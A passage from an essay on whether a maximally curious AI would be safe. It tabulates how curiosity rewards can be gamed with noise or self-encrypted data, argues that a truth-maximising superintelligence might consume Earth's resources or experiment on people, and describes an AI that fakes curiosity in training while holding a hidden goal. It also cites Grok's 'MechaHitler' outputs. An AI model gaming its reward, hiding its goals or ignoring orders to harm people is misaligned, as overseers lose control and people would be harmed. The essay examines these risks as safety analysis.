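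| Bonus | Something dull that scores well | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | An endless supply of new combinations of digits and colours | Mathematical proof |
| Prediction error | Random motion | Simulation |
| Disagreement between models | Random motion, if the models never converge | Simulation |
| Information gain | Boxes that the AI fills at random, seals and later opens | Argument from the formula |
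| Learning progress | Encrypted streams with keys revealed later | Argument from the formula |

The entry for information gain applies only if the designer counts the contents of such boxes among the facts worth knowing. An agent rewarded only for learning about people would ignore the boxes, which again raises the question of what it might do to people in order to learn.

### What would it cost to keep people free and healthy?

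Even an AI that cared about real truths and couldn't satisfy itself with puzzles would have other uses for the resources people consume. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence that valued truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free humans are an inefficient way to produce truths. Farms and cities take up land and energy that the AI could use for laboratories or computers. Free people also make poor experimental subjects, because they can leave, lie or refuse.

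This argument assumes that the AI has the power to take what people use and would gain by taking it. Schmidhuber's essay in Scientific American gives a reason to think the gain would be small. Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, and space suits robots better than it suits people. An AI that could collect the rest of the sunlight would lose very little by leaving Earth alone.

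Even if sparing Earth took few resources, an AI that maximised only what it learned would do so only if people taught it more than it could learn with those resources. Earth would also be the nearest source of materials, and at first probably the only one. The comparison with ants has the same weakness, because builders who have nothing against ants still pour concrete over their nests.

### The best reply for defenders

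A defender of Musk's idea could start by objecting that the critics are discussing a formula rather than curiosity itself. People who want to understand the universe don't feel they understand it better after decoding a message they encrypted themselves. Looks suggests building this into the reward by weighting progress by the importance of the data, so that an AI would be rewarded for progress on books and faces but not on pseudorandom digits.

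Weighting would remove the reward for the encryption device, but somebody would have to choose the weights. That brings back the question Musk hoped to avoid, since deciding what is important is much like deciding whose values to use. A high weight on faces would also make an AI interested in faces without making it care about people.

The better defence is to make curiosity one value among several. LessWrong's *complexity of value* gives a reason to include it: a future with every human value except novelty might consist of people replaying one perfect experience forever. Curiosity could also help an AI notice its own mistakes, including mistakes about what people want. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but says it can't be the whole plan for making one safe.

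If the AI also valued human welfare, people would be safer because it would give up little by leaving Earth alone. Suppose that what it can learn is proportional to the energy it controls, and that Earth accounts for a billionth of that energy. An AI that gave human welfare slightly more than a billionth of the weight it gave to learning would leave Earth to people. That weight would keep the AI from clearing people away for their resources, but not from running a harmful experiment that taught it a great deal. Similarly, a penalty for dangerous driving restrains a probing car only when the penalty outweighs the value of the information the car would gain. To prevent such experiments, the AI would need a much larger weight on welfare, or a rule against harming people that no amount of information could override.

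In both cases the welfare term or the rule would provide most of the protection, and developers would have to get the AI to adopt it. They might not even manage to instil the right kind of curiosity. Alexander describes an AI that learns to seem curious in training by exploring jungles and icy moons, but actually values knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system.

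Yudkowsky and Soares see an early sign of this problem in xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 Grok attacked Jews and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". The episode shows that asking a chatbot for well-supported claims doesn't ensure that it makes them. It is only weak evidence about curiosity, because an instruction to speak frankly is not a reward for learning.

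Alexander recommends training an AI to follow orders first. Musk could then order it to be maximally curious, and if it started dissecting people, he could order it to stop. An AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey.
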